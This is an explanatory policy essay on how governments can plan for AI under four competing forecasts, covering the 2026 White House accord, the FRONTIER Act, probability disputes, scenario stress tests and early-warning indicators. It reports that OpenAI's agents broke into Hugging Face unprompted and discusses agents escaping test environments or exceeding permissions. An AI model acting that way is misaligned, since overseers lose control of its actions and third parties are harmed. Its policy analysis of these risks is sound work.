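A denial forecast assumes that AI works poorly and will improve slowly, so governments have no reason to build power stations for it or negotiate treaties about it. On this view, they should refuse unproven systems in public services, enforce existing laws and stop subsidising the industry. These measures follow naturally from Bender and Hanna's forecast, but people can support them without accepting it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American civil liberties group, wants states to keep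 safety and testing requirements for AI because AI can harm people's rights.

Denial forecasters expect AI to spread quickly even though they think it works badly. Both can be true if buyers misjudge quality, and most buyers needn't be gullible. Suppose a system for processing benefit claims costs a council £60,000 a year and saves it £40,000, after allowing for the time staff spend fixing its errors. A hundred councils estimate the saving, and their estimates are normally distributed around the correct figure of £40,000, with a standard deviation of £20,000. About 16 councils will think the system is worth more than its price. Those councils buy it, and each loses £20,000 a year.

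| Situation | Councils that buy | Total loss per year, including any subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates are right on average | 16 | £320,000 |
| Advertising raises every estimate by £20,000 | 50 | £1 million |
| The government pays £20,000 of the price | 50 | £1 million |
| Both | 84 | £1.7 million |

(All the figures are invented.) The software is equally good in every row, so rapid adoption can't prove that it works. The denial programme can use consumer law to punish the advertising if it is false, and can end the subsidy to restore the full price. If the councils first had to see a published trial that reduced the standard deviation to £5,000, almost none would buy.

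Another advantage of enforcing existing law is that nobody has to define AI or predict its progress. If a company advertises that its tax software never makes mistakes, and it does, the claim is false whether the software uses a language model or a list of rules. An employer that unlawfully rejects older applicants can't excuse itself by saying that software ranked them.

But these laws mostly work after the harm is done, and only if somebody notices it. A woman whose benefit claim fails may not know that software assessed it, let alone that the software rejects people like her unusually often. The council needs to tell her that it used software, and someone with access to many decisions has to look for a pattern. A rule that requires notice and testing protects her more than a right to sue.

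If denial is wrong about quality, governments lose by refusing systems that work. A system that saved £80,000 would leave each council that refused it £20,000 a year worse off. The public could also suffer more mistakes. Morris points out that human officials make errors and have biases, and that biases in software may be easier to audit. If caseworkers get 8% of 100,000 claims wrong and an AI system would get 5% wrong, refusing the system causes 3,000 extra errors a year. A council that demands proof can avoid this if it compares the system with its own staff rather than with perfection. Morris also worries that people who follow advice to avoid chatbots will fall behind those who learn to use them.

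### What governments had signed or enacted by late 2026

The most prominent American agreement was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump signed on September 29th with six executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the heads of Microsoft and AMD among those who attended without signing.

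Each company that signed agreed to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It also agreed to hire an outside auditor or evaluator and to give a committee of independent directors responsibility for the whole system. Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

The accord treats unintended hacking by AI as a real danger, as doom forecasts do, but leaves the response to the companies, which did not agree to slow down. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or a single way of testing. Two companies could therefore pass their audits by meeting different standards. Amodei welcomed the accord as similar to his plan for embedded evaluators, but its terms would also allow an auditor who visits occasionally, and who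 would see much less than one with an employee's daily access.

The government was also promoting a hype forecast. On the day of the signing, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

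The table shows which forecast some of the main American measures presuppose.

| Measure | Date | Legally binding? | Forecast it presupposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | December 2025 | On federal agencies | Hype |
| Transparency laws for AI developers in California, New York and Illinois | 2025–2026 | Yes | A mild form of doom |
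| Colorado's rewritten AI law | May 2026 | Yes | Denial, in weakened form |
| White House accord | September 2026 | No | Doom, with companies policing themselves |
| Limits on Chinese developers renting restricted chips abroad | November 2026 | Yes | Hype or doom |
| Over 40 ballot measures restricting data centres | November 2026 | Yes | None in particular |

People can support one of these measures for reasons unrelated to the forecast beside it. Someone who votes against a data centre may think AI is useless or dangerous, or may not want a higher electricity bill. Chip controls can appeal to people who think AI will be powerful, whether they hope to win the race or to slow it.

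American policy has also both allowed and restricted Chinese access to chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped by then. In November the department moved to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in other countries.

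Someone who accepts a denial forecast would see Colorado's new AI law as a step backwards. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the state replaced its 2024 law with one based on notifying people. EPIC says the new law removes many important safety and testing requirements. Notice will help people find out that software assessed them, but they will have less assurance that anyone tested it first.

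The large redistribution plans remained proposals. The federal government had created investment accounts for newborn children, but these don't depend on any AI forecast. Fortune (2026) reported that Trump spoke in June of "giving back something to the public". Morris had found no concrete sign that the American government seriously planned to introduce a basic income, a wealth fund or a robot tax soon.

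Congress may go further in 2027, since the Democrats won both houses in November. In an exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their choice. But Trump can still veto bills, and Congress is divided over how far to override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would require incident reports, independent audits and continuing safety assessments from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce stop a developer from training or using a model that posed "an imminent catastrophic risk", even inside the company. That power would cover agents that weren't publicly available, like the ones that attacked Hugging Face. In November, Democrat Lori Trahan, who wrote the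 bill with Republican Jay Obernolte, published an outline of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes by the end of the month.

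## What can a government do when it cannot tell which forecast is right?

A finance minister may have to decide this year on licences for AI models, repairs to hospital software and retraining for accountants, without knowing whether AI will transform offices by 2031 or by 2060. The textbook method is to weight each outcome by its probability, so that a 10% chance of losing £100 billion counts the same as a certain loss of £10 billion. The minister then adds up the weighted costs and benefits of each policy and picks the one with the best total.

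### The dispute over probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the risk that AI wipes out humanity. An insurer can justify a probability by counting past accidents among similar drivers. Astronomers can justify one for a huge asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and know enough physics to extrapolate. There are no past cases of extinction from AI, and nobody has a theory of technology and government that allows extrapolation the way physics does.

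That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022, the median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The more worried AI experts and the less worried superforecasters still differed by a factor of at least 100 after months of trying to persuade one another. People also disagree about what the numbers mean. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, thought her estimate of 15% was optimistic.

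A forecaster's record on other questions doesn't help much. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always states the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second can exaggerate rare risks many times over. But a judge would need about a hundred million forecasts to tell them apart with confidence under the logarithmic scoring rule, which Metaculus uses, or a trillion under the Brier score. Those figures assume that the two answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true chance below 1%, roughly a thousand would be enough under the logarithmic rule. That is feasible, but the questions would have to be about things like bank failures, and skill at those might not carry over to AI.

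Narayanan and Kapoor object only to using these estimates in public policy. They accept governments using forecasts of economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on those. Their deeper point is that a state needs to justify restricting people's freedom for the restriction to be legitimate, and that several experts' feeling that the probability is about 5% is a weak reason.

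The AI Futures Project replies that uncertainty is no reason to act as if AI were safe. It cites a column from early March 2020 in which the economist Tyler Cowen described two views of COVID-19. Some people extrapolated its growth in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought this required too many unproven assumptions and that the world usually doesn't change so fast. Waiting for proof turned out to be wrong. The group chose this example in hindsight, though it also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Its comparison with nuclear war is more convincing, because governments prepare for one without agreeing on how likely it is. The middle half of Metaculus forecasts for the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%.

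Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible. A reader of their essay similarly objected that the policies should also help if the risk is high. Their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute comes close to accepting this, recommending policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong.

A government that refuses to estimate a probability still has to choose a policy, and its choice makes sense only for some probabilities. Suppose it is deciding who may release powerful models, and expects these costs (all invented):

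| Policy | Cost if the models prove manageable | Cost if they make a catastrophe possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may release any model | £0 | £100 billion |
| Outsiders test each model before release | £5 billion | £30 billion |
| Only a few licensed companies may build them | £30 billion | £10 billion |

Testing has the lowest expected cost if the chance of the bad case is anywhere between 7% and 56%, so the minister can choose it without knowing whether the true figure is 10% or 50%. If she allows every release because nobody can justify a number, she is acting as though the chance were below 7%.

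Narayanan and Kapoor answer this well by arguing that the costs are as uncertain as the probabilities, "not just in magnitude but also in direction". They think licences could make a catastrophe worse, because everyone would then depend on the same few models. If the £10 billion in the table should be £50 billion, licences are never the best choice, however likely the catastrophe. So a minister may learn more by asking whether a restriction would work than by asking experts how likely they think a catastrophe is.

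Probabilities are more useful for questions that will have an answer within a few years. Hickman (2024), in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, argues that probabilities complement scenarios and let people check who has been right about AI progress. She works for Metaculus, which publishes such forecasts, but the point is sound for anything that happens often enough for forecasts of it to be scored.

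### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025 the research centre CSET held a two-day workshop where people from both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. One participant, Nicholas Carlini, then worked with the *AI 2027* team and Narayanan and Kapoor to draft a statement that became Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

They agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI arrives. They expect that when AI takes over one task, people will probably move to another. When it automates part of AI research, they expect the other parts to limit the pace, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. The *AI 2027* team adds in a footnote that AI might stop being a normal technology somewhat before the first strong AGI.

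The statement also predicts that AI in this period will mostly be a tool that can't operate on its own for long. That already looks doubtful, because eight months later OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade of their statement, their normal-technology view has failed or is no longer useful. They don't expect this, because they think strong AGI can't come from a laboratory alone and would have to learn from long contact with the real world. If it arrived gradually in that way, they think their framework might survive.

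The test is fair, but a government can't use it as a warning. By the time everyone agreed that strong AGI was in use, the laws would be years late.

The policies that both camps support are more useful. Both would require developers of the most advanced models to disclose their safety measures, and would have independent auditors examine the models during training as well as at the end. They want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models. They also want governments to employ people who can evaluate the technology, especially where national security is at stake. And they agree that today's AI must not have autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

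Narayanan and Kapoor agree with the *AI 2027* team that alignment is unsolved, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit its power accordingly. But they disagree about how long such limits can work. The *AI 2027* team expects them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it thinks solving alignment first is extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor put more trust in forms of control other than alignment. For now, both views support the same spending, because nobody has solved alignment or finished developing the other controls.

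The last shared proposal is that the public should learn quickly about AI capabilities, safety incidents and test results. The two groups disagree about where recursive self-improvement would lead, but they agree that rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

### Which measures help under all four forecasts?

Nobody at that workshop represented hype or denial, so a policy that both camps support could still be a mistake if either of those forecasts is right. The table gives a rough judgement for all four forecasts.

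| Measure | Hype | Doom | Denial | Normalcy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency from developers | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Independent audits | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Incident reporting | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Technical experts in government | Helps | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| Keeping AI from running critical systems alone | Hurts later | Helps | Helps | Helps |
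| Promoting adoption | Hardly needed | Mixed | Hurts | Helps |
| Trials before public bodies buy AI | Delays benefits | Little effect | Helps | Helps |
| Open model releases | Mostly helps | Hurts | Mixed | Helps |
| Licences for powerful models | Hurts | Helps | Little effect | Hurts |

The first four measures help in every column, but for different reasons. A doom forecaster might learn from an incident report that agents are escaping their test environments. Bender and Hanna might learn from one that a benefits system is wrongly rejecting people. Under a normalcy forecast, other offices can use the report to look for the same fault, and under a hype forecast, developers can use it to fix faults before everyone depends on the product.

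A badly designed audit law can lose this advantage by covering only one kind of problem. The law has to require tests for dangerous capabilities, such as helping with biological weapons or breaking into other companies, as well as checks on error rates in everyday uses, such as deciding benefit claims. Requiring both costs more and takes two kinds of expert.

A government that has identified "no-regret" policies must still decide how much to spend on each. A minister with £100 million could put nearly all of it into tests for dangerous abilities or nearly all of it into tests of accuracy in hospitals. Both are worth having under any forecast, but the right split depends on which forecast she believes. She can limit how much rests on that judgement, but she can't avoid making it.

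Open releases and licences are harder because the benefit and harm of each come from the same feature. Both small accounting firms and criminals can use open models, and licences restrict both groups.

Governments can compromise by revising their rules as evidence comes in. They can allow releases below a tested level of ability, review that level every six months, and write down in advance what evidence would lead them to raise or lower it. The Knight essay says that compromise is unlikely to work, which seems right for a permanent rule. Licensing half the powerful models, for example, would create a privileged group of companies and still leave dangerous models in circulation.

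### Rehearsing several futures

Scenario exercises let officials prepare for several futures without deciding how likely each one is. The British government's main set is the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Its five scenarios vary six important uncertainties: AI's capability, who has access to it, its security, its adoption, its effect on jobs, and cooperation between countries. They assume no new action by the British government, so that officials can test policies against them.

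The paper recommends three exercises. In backcasting, officials describe the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In a stress test, they apply an existing plan to each scenario and see where it fails. In the third exercise, they ask what an unexpected shock would do, such as the failure of AI safety checks they had expected to work.

The table shows an example stress test of a government scheme that pays for accountancy apprenticeships. The middle column summarises the scenarios, and the last column is an illustration.

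| Scenario for 2030 | What happens to work | What happens to the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | AI displaces mainly junior staff, with accountancy among the worst-hit fields | Firms take fewer apprentices, but some want people to audit AI |
| Open Frontier | Considerable job losses, and widespread misuse of cheap models | Apprentices also need training in security |
| Augmented Growth | People stay involved in most tasks, and many new jobs appear | The scheme works if its content changes |
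| Transformation Economy | AI displaces a large share of office workers | Many apprentices finish with no job to go to |
| Take-Off | Entry-level hiring collapses in many fields | The scheme fails |

Junior accountants fare badly even in the mildest scenario, so the government should change their training now. It could teach apprentices to check AI's work, set the number of training places every year instead of five years at a time, and let apprentices transfer their credits to another trade. These changes would cost little in the Augmented Growth scenario and prevent a lot of wasted training in the Transformation Economy scenario.

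The five scenarios leave out an important possibility, that AI becomes highly capable but is little used. The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will lead to more adoption. It acknowledges that laws, habits or organisations could prevent this, but none of the scenarios explores that outcome, which is more or less the normalcy forecast. A department that used only these five would therefore not consider what to do if its own staff hardly used highly capable AI. The denial forecast is missing too, since even the lowest capability score means systems substantially better than today's.

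The Department of Health and Social Care narrowed the range further by assuming high capability and using only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. Officials reasoned that the health service's main question was how to use and govern advanced AI, not whether it would exist. The department then interviewed clinicians, regulators and people from the AI industry about whether the results were credible. Assuming high capability is a sensible way to prepare for change, but it won't show which plans would waste money if the technology disappoints.

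*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, presents five scenarios that differ mainly in how fast AI improves and how few organisations control it. Each is written as a story, and the most useful is "The Plateau", which has two endings. In it, progress has slowed by early 2027, open models are spreading, and a fictional company called FrontierAI gambles on one enormous training run.

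In the first ending, the run disappoints. AI shares crash, but open models keep prices low, and doctors and small firms have time to learn to use the models. In the second ending, the run succeeds, and four months later a rival releases an open model that is nearly as good. The rival has added safeguards against misuse, but outsiders remove them by December 2027. Ransomware then cripples shops and local councils. Governments hastily ban open publication of the largest models, but they cannot recall the ones already online.

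In both endings of one scenario, European governments leave open models alone, and whether that works depends on a training run they don't control. In another scenario, "Big AI", the United States restricts open models after a series of deepfake crises, and in one ending a handful of companies become too powerful for governments to challenge. Özcan and colleagues invented these scenarios, so they aren't evidence that either policy would fail. But they do suggest that before the next big release, a government should ask for a test of the model with its safeguards removed, since someone will probably remove them.

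### How long does a law take?

Slow diffusion gives a government time only if it can make laws faster than AI spreads. If American firms keep adopting AI at their recent pace, half of them will be using it about 3.4 years after July 2026. If a legislature had begun work that month on a law about who pays for AI's mistakes, and the law took three years to draft, pass and bring into force, it would take effect about five months before half of firms were using AI.

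The table shows what happens if adoption speeds up, using the same S-curve with a ceiling of 100% of firms.

| Speed of adoption | Half of firms use AI by | Share using it when the law takes effect | Share at which work on the law should have begun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent pace | End of 2029 | 47% | 24% |
| Twice as fast | Spring 2028 | 73% | 10% |
| Three times as fast | Autumn 2027 | 89% | 3% |

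If adoption is three times as fast, the law arrives almost two years late. By then, nearly nine in ten firms have settled into habits and contracts that the law may have to undo. To be on time, the legislature would have had to start when only 3% of firms used AI, and hardly any legislature would have taken up the subject that early.

The last column comes from the formula *a* = 1/(1 + e^(*rL*)), where *r* is the speed of adoption and *L* is the number of years the law takes. The result depends only on the product of *r* and *L*, so if adoption becomes three times as fast, a government can fully offset the change by cutting the time the law takes from three years to one.

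A government can do much of the slow work on a law before it knows whether the law is needed. Officials can draft the text, consult insurers and accountants, and train inspectors. The legislature can also pass the law early and let a minister bring it into force once AI adoption reaches a stated level. If adoption never reaches that level, the country will have wasted some drafting and training.

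Passing detailed rules early also has risks. The Knight essay warns that regulation can freeze products and ways of working before anyone knows which are good. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law within two years. An early law should therefore settle matters that won't change much, such as who is liable and who may inspect, and leave technical standards until later.

The share of firms using AI is also a crude guide to how urgently a government needs to act. If AI is spreading three times as fast in hospitals as in other organisations, the national figure may not be alarming until it is too late to respond.

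### Signs that should change the plan

A government can agree in advance which measurements would make it change its AI policy. Financial regulators already do something similar, although AI policy moves more slowly than markets. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, regulators introduced new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that automatically halt it after a sharp fall, so nobody has to debate whether the fall is serious while it is happening.

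In his World Bank slides, Narayanan gives a measure for each of his four stages. Benchmarks track methods, and "uplift studies", which test how much a tool helps people do their jobs, track products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track adaptation. A government that watched only the economic indicators would not see a sudden change until it reached the last stage.

A useful indicator must also be one on which the forecasts differ. Reliable success at simple tasks would be informative, because the *AI 2027* team thinks developers will plausibly fix AI's failures at them within five years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Continued failure wouldn't help distinguish the forecasts, since neither camp would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. Another record benchmark score wouldn't help either,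 because both camps in the Asterisk statement expect AI to beat most existing benchmarks soon.

The indicators below are suggestions, with the bodies best placed to measure them.

| Indicator | Who could measure it | What a high reading should prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Share of medical, benefit and tax decisions that AI makes without real human review | Regulators of each sector | Bring forward rules on liability and appeals |
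| Success of agents at everyday tasks on ordinary websites, including their worst errors | A public testing body such as Britain's AI Security Institute | Prepare for faster changes to jobs |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | Auditors working inside the laboratories | Tighten oversight of unreleased models |
| Cases where agents exceed their permissions | Cybersecurity agencies, from compulsory reports | Stricter containment before more agents run |
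| Months by which open models trail the best closed ones | The same public testing body | If the gap is long, use it to repair systems first |
| Firms that give up AI, and hours spent correcting it | National statistics offices | End subsidies for adoption |

The first indicator matters most for the normalcy forecast, because Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will stay slow where mistakes are serious. If many hospitals and tax offices began to let AI make high-stakes decisions within a year or two, a central part of their argument would be wrong, regardless of how quickly AI spread in low-stakes work such as copywriting. The last indicator guards against holding on to a forecast of fast progress for too long, because governments that plan only for that outcome will tend to read every disappointment as a delay.

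Some of these measures are easy to game. If a rule applies only to decisions made without human review, an agency can avoid it by paying someone to approve every decision without reading it. Someone who approves 2,000 decisions in a morning isn't reviewing them, so inspectors should check how often reviewers overrule the system and how long they spend on each case.

Automatic triggers can also give false alarms. The Census Bureau broadened its question about AI in November 2025, which could have set off a trigger even though firms had barely changed. A sensible rule would require two successive readings from the same question before acting, though a single incident would be enough if it were sufficiently serious.

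AI research is the hardest to measure because the laboratories hold the data. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of METR's reasoning about AI's part in the company's progress. A government would need a legal right to see such evidence, which is another reason to treat transparency as an early step. A government also needs better information about misuse. According to the Knight essay, researchers know strikingly little about how attackers use AI, and the public AI Incident Database draws on news stories, so it misses whatever journalists don't cover.

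Governments could pay for some of this research directly. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest "adversarial collaborations", in which researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand what each result would mean. The Asterisk statement described ongoing work on measures that would distinguish its two futures early. Until such measures exist, restrictive laws could carry an expiry date. A licensing law might lapse after three years unless the latest data justified renewing it, so legislators would have to review the evidence even if nothing dramatic had happened.
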